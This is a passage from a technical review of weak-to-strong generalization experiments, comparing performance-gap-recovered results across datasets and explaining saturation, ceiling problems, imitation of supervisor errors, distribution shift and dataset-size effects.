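A better supervisor can make one dataset look worse and another look better, depending on whether the gain is measured as PGR or in absolute terms. When Qwen-1.8B replaces GPT-2 as supervisor, the absolute gain on SciQ falls by two thirds, while its PGR hardly changes. On BoolQ, the absolute gain nearly doubles even though the performance gap shrinks by more than half, so PGR rises from 0.04 to 0.18.

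Amazon Polarity is missing from the table because Mulgund and Pabbaraju present their results as charts of loss and accuracy, without PGRs. They used GPT-2 to supervise the larger GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL on four of the datasets in OpenAI's code. They froze the student's internal layers and trained only a final layer that mixes 100 simple classifiers. They also swapped the roles of the weak labels and the student's predictions in the usual loss function. The student's test loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true labels, was lower than the supervisor's on all four datasets.

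The loss also fell as the student grew. Accuracy held steady or rose with student size on SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, but not on BoolQ. Mulgund and Pabbaraju warn that their accuracies are lower than OpenAI's, partly because they trained only a small part of each model. Their results can't fill in the PGRs missing from the table, but they are a second case, with different students, in which BoolQ is the least favourable dataset.

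### Whether a dataset keeps its rank

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares seven training methods, each with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors. SciQ has the highest PGR in all fourteen combinations of method and supervisor. With ordinary fine-tuning, CosmosQA is second and BoolQ last under both supervisors. BoolQ is last under every method when GPT-2 is the supervisor, but with Qwen-1.8B it has a higher PGR than CosmosQA under four of the seven methods.

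These fourteen comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same student model and the same three ceilings. If Qwen-14B learned SciQ especially well during pretraining, SciQ would rank first every time, whichever model supervised the student. If the datasets themselves cause the ranking, it should also hold with a different student.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) varied the student on SciQ in *EnsemW2S*, again with OpenAI's code. They found lower PGRs for Qwen-1.8B than for GPT-2-XL, although the two are similar in size. They also found very different ceilings for the two models, and concluded that capability distinguishes weak models from strong ones better than size does. SciQ's PGR was nearly the same with two supervisors in the table above, but it can evidently change with the student.

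Agrawal and colleagues' most striking result is a PGR above 1 for GPT-2-medium supervising GPT-2-large. However, the weak labels came from a group of supervisors trained with AdaBoost, which trains several classifiers in turn, gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. These labels were more accurate than those of a single GPT-2-medium, so the result shows what better supervision can achieve on SciQ and isn't comparable with the PGRs of about 0.45 from ordinary fine-tuning.

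Neighbouring GPT-2 models can also be close in accuracy, which makes extreme PGRs easier to reach. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, reports accuracies of 65.0% for GPT-2 and 69.9% for GPT-2-medium from one run of OpenAI's code. GPT-2-medium scored 65.5% when GPT-2 supervised it, a PGR of 0.1. Each model also supervised a fresh copy of itself, which changed accuracy by +0.2 points for GPT-2 and −1.0 for GPT-2-medium. The 0.5-point gain behind the PGR is only half the size of that 1.0-point drop, so it is weak evidence of any effect.

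*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports results on HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ETHICS-cm, which is presumably the commonsense morality part of ETHICS and not among OpenAI's 22 datasets. In three model pairs with a valid PGR on all four datasets, MMLU always ranks first (0.39, 0.55 and 0.22) and ETHICS-cm always ranks last (−2.25, −0.52 and −2.44), while HellaSwag and GSM8K swap places between them. HellaSwag's PGR ranges from −0.17 to 0.40, so its sign depends on the models.

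The negative values on ETHICS-cm are inflated by the small gap between supervisor and ceiling, but the students did score below their supervisors. In the first of these pairs, the student scored 67.2% and the ceiling was 84.2%. A PGR of −2.25 implies that the supervisor scored about 79%, so training on weak labels left the student almost 12 points below its supervisor.

QuaRTz, one of OpenAI's 22 datasets, provides the strongest evidence that a dataset has no fixed gain. Agrawal and colleagues tested many pairs of Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes, on it and averaged three runs for each pair. Here are their results for ordinary training with the largest student, Pythia-2.8B. The PGRs are calculated from the averages.

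| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49.4% | 50.2% | 73.4% | 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | 51.4% | 51.5% | 73.2% | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M | 58.3% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −0.17 |
| Pythia-1B | 62.1% | 61.5% | 73.3% | −0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 69.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% | −0.41 |

The two smallest supervisors score close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their labels contain almost nothing to learn from. The other three are clearly better than chance, but the student still doesn't beat them. The scores have standard errors of about 0.5 to 1.4 points, so no single loss in the table is conclusive. But smaller students show the same pattern. When Pythia-410M supervises Pythia-1B or Pythia-1.4B, the loss is about 3 points, which is more than three standard errors.

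EleutherAI, by contrast, found a positive PGR on QuaRTz, since it ran all of OpenAI's datasets and QuaRTz was not among the four it excluded. The models and the task format are both possible reasons for the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues trained their models to generate the answer, then checked which option the model gave the highest probability. EleutherAI asked its models for a yes or no on one answer at a time.

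Agrawal and colleagues obtained a much better result on QuaRTz with newer models. The Qwen2.5-3B supervisor scored 81.3%, the Qwen2.5-7B student 85.0% and the ceiling 88.8%, for a PGR of 0.49. But the student also trained on the half of the data with true labels. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on that half alone, it scored 83.5%, so the weak labels account for only about 1.5 of the 3.7 points by which the student beat its supervisor.

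The datasets at the top and bottom of a ranking seem to keep their places better than those in the middle, as one would expect if real differences between datasets and differences between model pairs are of similar size. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two studies with three or four datasets each, and neither varies the supervisor and the student independently across a wide range of datasets.

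### Why the numbers cannot be pooled

In the results from OpenAI, EleutherAI and the papers with named datasets, students usually beat their supervisors, although QuaRTz and ETHICS-cm are exceptions. The size of the gain varies between datasets even when the models and training method stay the same. The experiments differ too much to combine all the results into one table and look for patterns.

| Study | Supervisor → student | Part of the student trained | Training target | Score |
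|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Many pairs from the GPT-4 family | All weights | Weak labels | Accuracy |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | Small added weights | Weak labels mixed with the student's own predictions | ROC AUC |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | All weights | Weak labels | Accuracy |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | GPT-2 → larger GPT-2 models | Final layer | Weak labels, with a reversed loss | Loss and accuracy |

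Any of these differences could change a dataset's result by as much as results differ between datasets. A PGR based on AUC can have the opposite sign from one based on accuracy for the same predictions. The amount of training data also varies, with the CosmosQA student getting 5,000 weakly labelled examples in one paper and up to 10,000 in another. The close match between the CosmosQA PGRs of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22 could therefore be a coincidence rather than a successful replication, since the models, data sizes and ceilings differed.

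EleutherAI's figures should be compared with OpenAI's results for smaller students, not with the headline figure for GPT-4, because PGR rises with student size in OpenAI's results. EleutherAI estimated where its pair would fall on OpenAI's charts by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On these assumptions, Llama 3 8B corresponds to a model with roughly 60,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

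Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. For example, SciQ's PGR is higher than BoolQ's by 0.42 when GPT-2 supervises Qwen-14B and by 0.27 when Qwen-1.8B does. A new experiment that included both datasets could check whether SciQ still leads with its own models and scoring method, even if its PGRs all differed from the published ones. With enough shared datasets, researchers could compare whole rankings.

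## Diagnosing zero, negative and undefined gains

On BoolQ, the student gained only one of the 25 points available, a PGR of 0.04. OpenBookQA has no PGR because EleutherAI's supervisor was already almost perfect, which left its student nothing to gain. In a table of results, both look like datasets on which weak supervision failed.

Four checks can distinguish these cases. The first two need only the three models' scores, the third needs their predictions for each test item, and the fourth needs one more evaluation of the supervisor. It makes sense to run them in this order, after confidence intervals have ruled out noise, because there is no point in explaining a low PGR if there was no gap to recover.

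### Saturation

A dataset is saturated when the supervisor, student and ceiling all score close to the maximum. EleutherAI excluded four datasets for this reason, OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets. With every ROC AUC above 0.999, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is at most 0.001, which is far too small for a meaningful PGR.

OpenBookQA's official test set has 500 questions. If each contributes one right and one wrong answer, there are 250,000 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and an AUC of 0.999 means that the model ranks 250 of these pairs incorrectly. A single right answer ranked below half of the wrong ones would account for all 250.

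Saturation depends on the models and the metric as well as the dataset. Accuracy may still show a usable gap where AUC doesn't, so it is worth checking first. If accuracy is saturated too, the options are to use a weaker supervisor or a harder version of the dataset, such as SciQ without its supporting paragraphs.

A near-perfect score from a small supervisor should also raise suspicion. According to the Allen Institute for AI, OpenBookQA requires multi-step reasoning and common knowledge beyond its "book" of science facts, and strong neural baselines scored around 50%. Those baselines are old and had to choose between several answers, so a newer model answering yes/no questions should do better. But a model with half a billion parameters making almost no mistakes would be extraordinary.

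The ETHICS results are odd for similar reasons. OpenAI's list contains only four ETHICS datasets, so the three that EleutherAI excluded probably include at least two of Justice, Deontology and Virtue. Burns and colleagues included Justice, Deontology and Virtue in a set of seven "representative" tasks for a prompting experiment, which would be a strange choice if small models could solve them perfectly.

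One possible explanation is a formatting leak, where the text of an item gives away its label. For example, converting the questions to yes/no items might leave different punctuation after right and wrong answers, or copy the answer key into the prompt. EleutherAI doesn't explain the scores, so this is unconfirmed.

A researcher who finds such a score can test for a leak by training a small classifier on the answers without the questions. Wrong answers written by crowd workers often differ slightly in style from right ones, so this classifier would normally score somewhat above 50%, but a score near 100% would mean that the task can be solved without the question. Reading a few dozen items from each class and searching the training set for copies of test items would also help.

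The gap can also disappear when none of the models can do the task, as with the Anthropic preference data that Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out. It nearly disappeared in Jeon and colleagues' results on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, where the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling for a 7-billion-parameter student was 27.6%. If the questions have four options, both scores are barely above chance. A 70-billion-parameter student raised the ceiling to 36.4% and widened the gap to more than 10 points, so the small gap was due to the choice of student rather than the dataset.

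### A ceiling at or below the supervisor

PGR assumes that the larger model does better than the smaller one when both train on true labels. If it does worse, the performance gap is negative and the sign of PGR no longer shows whether the student beat its supervisor. Here are four invented results with a supervisor at 75%:

| Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | Performance gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
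| 77% | 73% | +2 points | −2 points | −1 |
| 74% | 73% | −1 point | −2 points | 0.5 |
| 72% | 73% | −3 points | −2 points | 1.5 |
| 77% | 75% | +2 points | 0 points | undefined |

The student in the first row is the best of the three models, yet its PGR is −1. The student in the third row is the worst, but its PGR of 1.5 looks like a very good result. A script that calculates PGR without checking the gap will report both values without warning, and they will distort any average that includes them.

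Under inverse scaling, the ceiling falls as the student grows, so it can drop below the supervisor. Burns and colleagues list the datasets with inverse scaling among the cases where their confidence loss helps little or does harm, but they don't specify whether any ceiling fell below a supervisor. On chess puzzles, they also saw possible inverse scaling in students trained on weak labels. That lowers PGR but doesn't reverse its sign, as long as the ceiling stays above the supervisor.

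A more ordinary explanation is a badly trained ceiling. Large models can need a different learning rate from small ones, and a few thousand examples may not be enough to train a new output layer well. The ceiling can also be too low because the student had an advantage that the ceiling model lacked. When Burns and colleagues gave students on the ChatGPT preference data an extra round of language-model training on the task's text, they gave the ceiling model the same training, and PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, the measured improvement would have included the benefit of the extra training itself as well as any better use of the weak labels.

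To tell which explanation is right, the researcher can retrain the ceiling with several learning rates and seeds, choosing the best run on validation data with true labels, and plot its accuracy against model size. If the ceiling rises above the supervisor, the original was undertrained. If larger models still do worse, the inverse scaling is probably real, and the researcher should report only the absolute gain.

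### Imitation of the supervisor's errors

If the gap is wide but the gain is close to zero, the student may have learned to reproduce the supervisor's predictions, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues measure this with *student-supervisor agreement*, the share of test items on which the two models give the same answer. At 100% agreement, the two accuracies are equal and PGR is 0. A replication should save the supervisor's predictions on the test set, since they are needed to calculate agreement.

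A single agreement figure combines agreement on right answers, which is good, with agreement on wrong ones, which is not. Burns and colleagues therefore also calculate it separately for the items that the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong. On a yes/no task, these two figures determine the absolute gain:

gain = (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*) − *a*(1 − *R*)

where *a* is the supervisor's accuracy, *R* is the agreement on items it gets right and *W* is the agreement on items it gets wrong. The first term is the share of the test set on which the student corrects an error. The second is the share on which it adds a new one. Consider three invented students of a supervisor with 70% accuracy:

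| Student | *R* | *W* | Overall agreement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 98% | 95% | 97.1% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 70.1% |
| Makes different errors | 85% | 65% | 79.0% | 10.5 points | 10.5 points | 70.0% |
| Generalizes | 95% | 50% | 81.5% | 15.0 points | 3.5 points | 81.5% |

The first two students have a PGR of about 0, but only the first is imitating its supervisor. The second corrects a third of the supervisor's errors and makes as many new errors as it corrects, so the more likely cause is unstable training or a task that is difficult for the student. Its overall agreement with the supervisor is close to that of the third student, which gains 11.5 points, so overall agreement can't replace the split.

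If overall agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must share some of the supervisor's errors, because a student that shared none could agree only on the 70% of items that the supervisor labeled correctly. If agreement is lower than the student's own accuracy, the student rejects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement this low in a few settings with the confidence loss, which reduced agreement mainly on the items that the supervisor got wrong.

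*W* can be high even if the student isn't copying the supervisor. A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong agree. An item that is hard for the supervisor is also probably harder than average for the student. The ceiling model provides a baseline because it never trained on the weak labels. If it repeats 30% of the supervisor's errors and the student repeats 60%, the weak labels are the likely cause of the difference. If both repeat 60%, the shared errors may be on items that are too hard for the larger model.

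Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to learn those errors and training rewards them for doing so. Imitation is therefore a more plausible explanation for a zero gain when the student is small.

They also induced pure imitation deliberately. They added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt ("I think this is correct" or "incorrect") and asked for the student's own, so the student could reproduce the weak labels by copying one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 (error 0.003). With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046 (error 0.108). The datasets, true labels and weak labels were unchanged, so the fall must come from how easy the weak labels were to copy.

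A second experiment used SciQ and linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's frozen internal activations. The supervisors saw only the first *k* features of the activations, while the student saw all of them, so it could in principle reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors and agreed with them much more often than they were right.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the weak labels with true labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the weak labels' accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, so it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. A dataset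 can therefore show no gain even when its weak labels are as accurate as those of a dataset with a large gain.

Imitation can't explain a clearly negative gain, because a perfect copy scores the same as the original. A student that does worse than its supervisor must add more errors than it corrects. When Pythia-410M supervised Pythia-2.8B on QuaRTz, the student scored 2.6 points lower than its supervisor, so it must have made new errors on at least 2.6% of the test items. One proposed cause is that the student has too few examples from which to learn better patterns of its own. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a forum summary of research on this idea, lists the outcome in this case as "worse than weak model".

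### A supervisor trained on different data

The standard experiment splits one dataset at random, so the supervisor labels examples of the same kind as those it trained on. If the two halves differ (a distribution shift), the weak labels will be less accurate than the supervisor was on its original test set, and their errors may be more systematic.

To check for a shift between the supervisor's training data and the items it labels, the researcher can compare the supervisor's accuracy on held-out items from its own half with its accuracy on the student's half. After a random split, the two accuracies should differ only by noise. A shift can arise by accident if the dataset file is sorted by topic or source and the script takes the first half for the supervisor, or if a few long passages account for most of the items. One could also arise if the supervisor trains on SciQ with the supporting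 paragraphs and labels questions without them.

Jeon and colleagues created shifts deliberately. In their text experiments, the supervisor trained on Amazon reviews by one group of reviewers and labelled reviews by another, or trained on Indian medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and labelled American ones (MedQA). The students and ceilings trained and took their tests on the new data. The table gives the PGR for eight training methods and five pairs of models:

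| | Amazon: Llama 1B → 8B | Amazon: Qwen 0.5B → 7B | Amazon: Qwen 0.5B → 14B | MedQA: Qwen 0.5B → Meditron-7B | MedQA: Qwen 0.5B → Meditron-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap | 4.0 points | 4.4 points | 9.3 points | 1.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Confidence loss | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
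| Adaptive confidence loss | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Average of three supervisors | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Co-supervised learning | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Bayesian ensemble | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.78 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| RAVEN | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Bootstrapping passes the labels through a medium-sized model before they reach the student. Co-supervised learning uses several specialized supervisors and picks the label closest to the student's own earlier prediction. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns during training how much weight to give each of three supervisors.

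Ordinary fine-tuning, the plain confidence loss, bootstrapping and RAVEN each have a positive PGR for all five pairs. Excluding the Bayesian ensemble, the negative results are tiny in absolute terms. The Llama student lost 0.3 points with adaptive confidence loss, Meditron-7B lost less than 0.1 when three supervisors were averaged, and the two Meditron students lost 0.4 and 0.5 with co-supervised learning.

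The Bayesian ensemble, by contrast, lost 1.0 to 7.3 points. The shift can't be the main cause, because on Amazon reviews the method lost more without a shift (3.5 points with Llama and 4.5 with Qwen-7B) than with one. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method, so these results are evidence about that implementation more than about the datasets.

The PGR of ordinary fine-tuning is lower with the shift than without it, at 0.11 against 0.31 for Llama and 0.30 against 0.53 for Qwen-7B. PGR fell because the performance gap more than doubled for both pairs. The absolute gain hardly changed for Llama (0.4 points with the shift, 0.5 without) and rose for Qwen-7B (1.4 against 0.9). The students also had more training examples in the shifted version, which Jeon and colleagues believe raised their PGR, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift.

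The Amazon shift was also mild, with the supervisors only about 1.5 points less accurate on the new reviewers. The image experiments with AlexNet as supervisor tested much harsher shifts, using 19 types of artificial corruption. On clean photographs, AlexNet scored about 56% and the student's PGR was 0.74, but the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 corruption types.

That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. With the original AlexNet, 6 of the 19 PGRs are negative, those for frost, glass blur and four kinds of random noise. With copies whose last layer Jeon and colleagues had retrained, 14 are negative, including the same six. One of the 14, for fog, may be a mistake, since the student's accuracy in the same table is slightly higher than AlexNet's.

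These six are the most convincing failures. On the noisy photographs, AlexNet was right only 4 to 9% of the time, and the ceiling was more than 30 points higher. With a gap that wide, a PGR of −0.02 is a precise measurement of almost no gain. The students scored less than 2 points below AlexNet, even on glass blur, but recovered none of the gap. The largest positive PGRs were for changes in colour saturation and brightness, where AlexNet still scored over 40%.

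Natural shifts can have a similar effect. When AlexNet labelled wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the student gained 3 points out of a possible 51. On satellite images from a different period, the student lost half a point, when it could have gained more than 33.

A shift also makes a single run less reliable. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their random seeds, and the supervisors' accuracies varied far more on shifted data than on data like their training set. A failure with one supervisor might therefore not occur with another.

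### Measurement failures and real failures

A measurement failure means that the experiment couldn't have detected a gain, or that PGR gives the wrong impression of it. A real failure means that there was a gap and the student didn't close it. The results so far divide as follows:

| Result | Type | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA and three ETHICS datasets (EleutherAI) | Measurement | No gap in AUC | Test for a leak, then try accuracy |
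| MedQA with Meditron-7B (Jeon and colleagues) | Measurement | Supervisor and ceiling both near chance | Use a more capable student |
| Any dataset with a ceiling below the supervisor | Measurement | PGR has the wrong sign | Retrain the ceiling, report the absolute gain |
| Supervisor's verdict in the prompt (Burns and colleagues) | Real | Student copies the weak labels | None, since the failure was deliberate |
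| Noisy photographs (Jeon and colleagues) | Real | Gap of over 30 points, none of it recovered | Train the supervisor on similar data |
| BoolQ with GPT-2 and Qwen-14B | Real, cause unknown | Gap of 25 points, gain of 1 | Split the agreement |
| QuaRTz with Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B | Real, cause unknown | Gap of 15 points, loss of 2.6 | Split the agreement, try another task format |

The ETHICS-cm results belong partly to both types, because the students did perform worse than their supervisors, but the small gaps exaggerated their negative PGRs.

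A comparison of gains across datasets should exclude measurement failures but keep real failures. The rule for excluding a dataset should depend only on the supervisor and the ceiling. If datasets are excluded for low student scores, the remaining ones will show positive gains regardless of how often students fail to improve on their supervisors. EleutherAI's exclusions follow this rule, because the supervisor and ceiling alone left no room for a measurable gain on those four datasets. The selection therefore does not explain its positive PGRs on the other 21.

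## Whether dataset size or label balance explains the spread

Dataset size and label balance are the easiest explanations to check, because doing so only requires counting labels. Both could plausibly matter, since the number of weak labels affects how well the student learns the task and how closely it can copy its supervisor, and an uneven mix of yes and no labels can push the student towards one answer.

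### Correlations across about 20 datasets

The obvious test is to correlate dataset size or label balance with PGR. Each dataset supplies one point, such as its number of training items and its PGR. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and *r*² is the share of the variance in PGR that a straight line accounts for. Logarithms or ranks of dataset size are better than raw counts, because sizes are very uneven and one huge dataset can otherwise determine the result.

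To check whether *r* could be due to chance, calculate

t = *r* × √((*k* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

where *k* is the number of datasets, and compare it with the t distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. For the 21 datasets that EleutherAI kept, *r* must exceed about 0.43 in size to reach the 5% level. For 15 datasets, the threshold is about 0.51.

These are high thresholds for a single property of a dataset. The table gives the test's approximate power, the chance that it detects a real correlation.

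| True correlation | Share of variance | Power with 21 datasets | Power with 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 65% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 96% | 85% |

A property that accounts for a quarter of the variance would therefore be missed about one time in three with 21 datasets, and about half the time with 15. A null result is also weak evidence that a property is unrelated to the gains. Even if the measured correlation across 21 datasets is exactly 0, its 95% interval runs from −0.43 to 0.43, so the property could account for almost a fifth of the variance.

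Measurement error reduces the power further. Suppose that the measured PGRs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each has a standard error of 0.17, as in the earlier example. The noise shrinks a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.37 on average, and the power with 21 datasets falls from 65% to 37%.

Running more pairs of models on the same datasets helps only a little in testing whether dataset size explains the spread. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets, a total of 180 runs. A dataset's size is the same for all 12 pairs, so the runs cover only 15 sizes. The extra runs make each dataset's average gain more precise, but they don't provide 180 independent points, with which a correlation of 0.15 would be significant. The design is better suited to what Goel and colleagues were studying,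 the similarity of the two models' errors, because that differs from run to run.

Testing several properties raises the threshold again. If five unrelated properties have no effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one reaches the 5% level. The simplest correction is to test each at the 1% level, which requires a correlation of 0.55 with 21 datasets or 0.64 with 15. Trying both size and log size, or both PGR and absolute gain, also adds tests.

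Even if dataset size correlates with PGR, the correlation is hard to interpret because size is also related to other properties, such as task type. The three largest multiple-choice datasets, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CosmosQA, all test common sense. If they had high PGRs, size and task type would explain them equally well. Varying the size of a single dataset avoids this problem.

### Why more weak labels could reduce the gain

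Burns and colleagues argue that with unlimited data, PGR should fall to 0. The reason lies in the loss function. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of *p* and the student gives it *q*, the student's loss on that item is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. This is true whether or not the supervisor is right. If the correct answer is "no" and the supervisor puts 0.8 on "yes", the student also minimizes its loss by putting 0.8 on "yes".

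With a small training set, many classifiers fit the weak labels about equally well, and pretraining makes the student more likely to learn one that is close to the real task. Each additional example rules out some classifiers that differ from the supervisor. With unlimited data, only an exact copy of the supervisor has the lowest possible loss, and that copy has the same accuracy as the supervisor.

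The argument assumes that the student can represent everything its supervisor does and that it trains long enough to learn to copy the supervisor. Real experiments use limited data and only a few passes over it, and Burns and colleagues give this as the reason their students don't simply imitate. They don't estimate how much data imitation would take.

Their results on the ChatGPT preference data show the effect beginning. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then started to drop well before the end of the first pass through the data. Every batch is new during a first pass, so the student couldn't have been memorizing individual items and was presumably learning the supervisor's systematic errors. This nearly tests the effect of adding weak labels, although the student's weights and learning rate may also change during a pass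 for reasons unrelated to the number of labels.

A student seems to need a lot of data to copy its supervisor completely. In the SciQ experiment with linear probes, the student trained on 13,000 weak labels and still disagreed with its supervisor on some test items, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and light regularization. If 13,000 labels aren't quite enough in a setting designed to make copying easy, size alone is unlikely to reduce PGR to 0 on an ordinary NLP dataset.

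Burns and colleagues expect a student with enough data to average out random label errors, so more labels can help when the errors are random. If the student can predict the errors, more labels can instead do harm.

### Why more weak labels could increase the gain

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how averaging could produce a gain. It treats fine-tuning as linear regression on a pretrained model's features. Each model needs only a limited number of feature directions for the task (its *intrinsic dimension*), and the two models' directions may partly overlap.

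The analysis concerns the part of the supervisor's error that comes from noise in its own training labels. Statisticians call this part the variance, because it would be different if the supervisor had trained on another sample. If the supervisor had plenty of true labels, the share of its variance that the student inherits is approximately

[*o* + (*d*ₛ / *N*) × (*d*_w − *o*)] / *d*_w

where *d*ₛ and *d*_w are the intrinsic dimensions of the student and the supervisor, *o* is the overlap between them, and *N* is the number of weak labels.

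The student reproduces all of the variance in the overlap, however many weak labels it gets. Outside the overlap, the factor *d*ₛ/*N* reduces the variance, so doubling the number of weak labels halves the variance there. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two ways to identify the make of a car. If the supervisor relies on the shape of the body and the student on the logo, the supervisor's mistakes about body shapes act like random noise in the student's training labels and average out.

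They also estimate these dimensions for SST-2, the film review dataset. The student, Electra, has an intrinsic dimension of about 700. One of the supervisors, BERT-Medium, has a dimension of about 4,000, and the overlap is only 8.5. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Weak labels (*N*) | *d*ₛ / *N* | Share of the supervisor's variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 3,500 | 0.20 | 20% |
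| 7,000 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.02 | 2.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand labels. Going from 1,000 to 7,000 labels removes 60% of the supervisor's variance, while going from 7,000 to 30,000 removes less than 8% more. If other NLP tasks have similar dimensions, this effect should set the smallest datasets apart but make little difference between medium-sized and large ones.

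This analysis and the unlimited-data argument reach opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about the student. In the unlimited-data argument, the student can represent all of the supervisor's errors. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, it can represent only those in the overlap, so no amount of data makes it copy the others.

They also assume that both models could do the task almost perfectly with enough true labels, which leaves noise as the main source of error. That is plausible for film reviews but less so for SciQ without supporting paragraphs, where GPT-2 scored almost 30 points below the Qwen-14B ceiling. GPT-2 probably lacks much of the scientific knowledge, and a new sample of training questions wouldn't change that. In simulations with little noise, Dong and colleagues found that the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

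### True labels and weak labels together

A larger dataset also gives the supervisor more true labels, which can lower PGR. Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on PGR that rises and then falls as the number of true labels grows. Suppose the dimensions are again those of SST-2, there are 30,000 weak labels, and the two models' errors with unlimited true labels add up to 1% of the noise variance. The lower bound is then 0.86 with 5,000 true labels, 0.93 with 10,000, 0.90 with 30,000 and 0.72 with 100,000.

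The fall happens because, once the supervisor has enough true labels, its remaining errors come from limits in its features instead of noise. The formula doesn't guarantee that the student corrects those errors. The numbers are only lower bounds on PGR, which is defined here by squared error instead of accuracy, so they aren't forecasts for a real dataset.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they trained models to estimate people's ages from 20,000 photographs. Adding either weak or true labels reduced the student's error. PGR rose with the number of weak labels, with diminishing returns, but fell as the number of true labels grew because the supervisor, student and ceiling improved at different rates.

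The standard weak-to-strong experiment splits a dataset in half, so doubling the dataset doubles both the ground-truth labels used to train the weak supervisor and the weak labels used to train the strong student. The effects of these two increases on PGR can partly cancel, so a correlation near zero between dataset size and PGR could mean either that size has no effect or that it has two opposing effects.

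### Gains that appear and then fade

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found both kinds of size effect in one artificial task. Each item contains random noise and two patterns that indicate its label. A pattern can be easy or hard, and the supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy ones. In the simulation, 40% of the items had only easy patterns, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor can only guess on the hard-only items, so its best possible accuracy is about 85%. After training on 5,000 true labels, it scored 85.1%.

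The items with both patterns are what make a gain possible. The supervisor labels them correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student, a more flexible network, can learn the hard pattern from the same items. Oh and colleagues trained it on three different numbers of weak labels:

| Weak labels | Accuracy on the weak labels | Accuracy on true test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Reaches 100% | Stays close to the supervisor's |
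| 2,000 | Rises faster than test accuracy at first | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Close to the supervisor's accuracy early on, then rises | Almost perfect early on, then falls |

With 75 items, the student can fit every label by memorizing the noise, which differs from item to item and doesn't help on the test set. With 2,000, it still memorizes noise but also learns the hard patterns. With 20,000, the patterns recur so often that it learns them before it memorizes much. At that stage it disagrees with the weak labels where they are wrong, which is why its accuracy on the weak labels is no higher than the supervisor's.

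Oh and colleagues offer an informal explanation for the later decline. Once the student fits the correctly labelled items well, those items have little influence on further training. The mislabelled hard-only items then have most of the influence and push the student away from the patterns it has learned.

The theory also indicates how many weak labels a task needs. Whether the student gains from fitting all of its labels depends on

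*N* × *p*² × *h*⁴ / (*σ*⁴ × *D*)

where *p* is the share of items with both patterns, *h* is the strength of the hard patterns, *σ* is the strength of the noise and *D* is the number of input dimensions. With the settings of the simulation, this comes to about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The student generalizes well above one constant and poorly below another, although the theory doesn't specify either value.

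Because *p* is squared, a dataset with half as many two-pattern items needs four times as many weak labels. Five thousand labels could be enough for one dataset and far too few for another. Size could therefore matter on every dataset and still correlate poorly with the gain across datasets.

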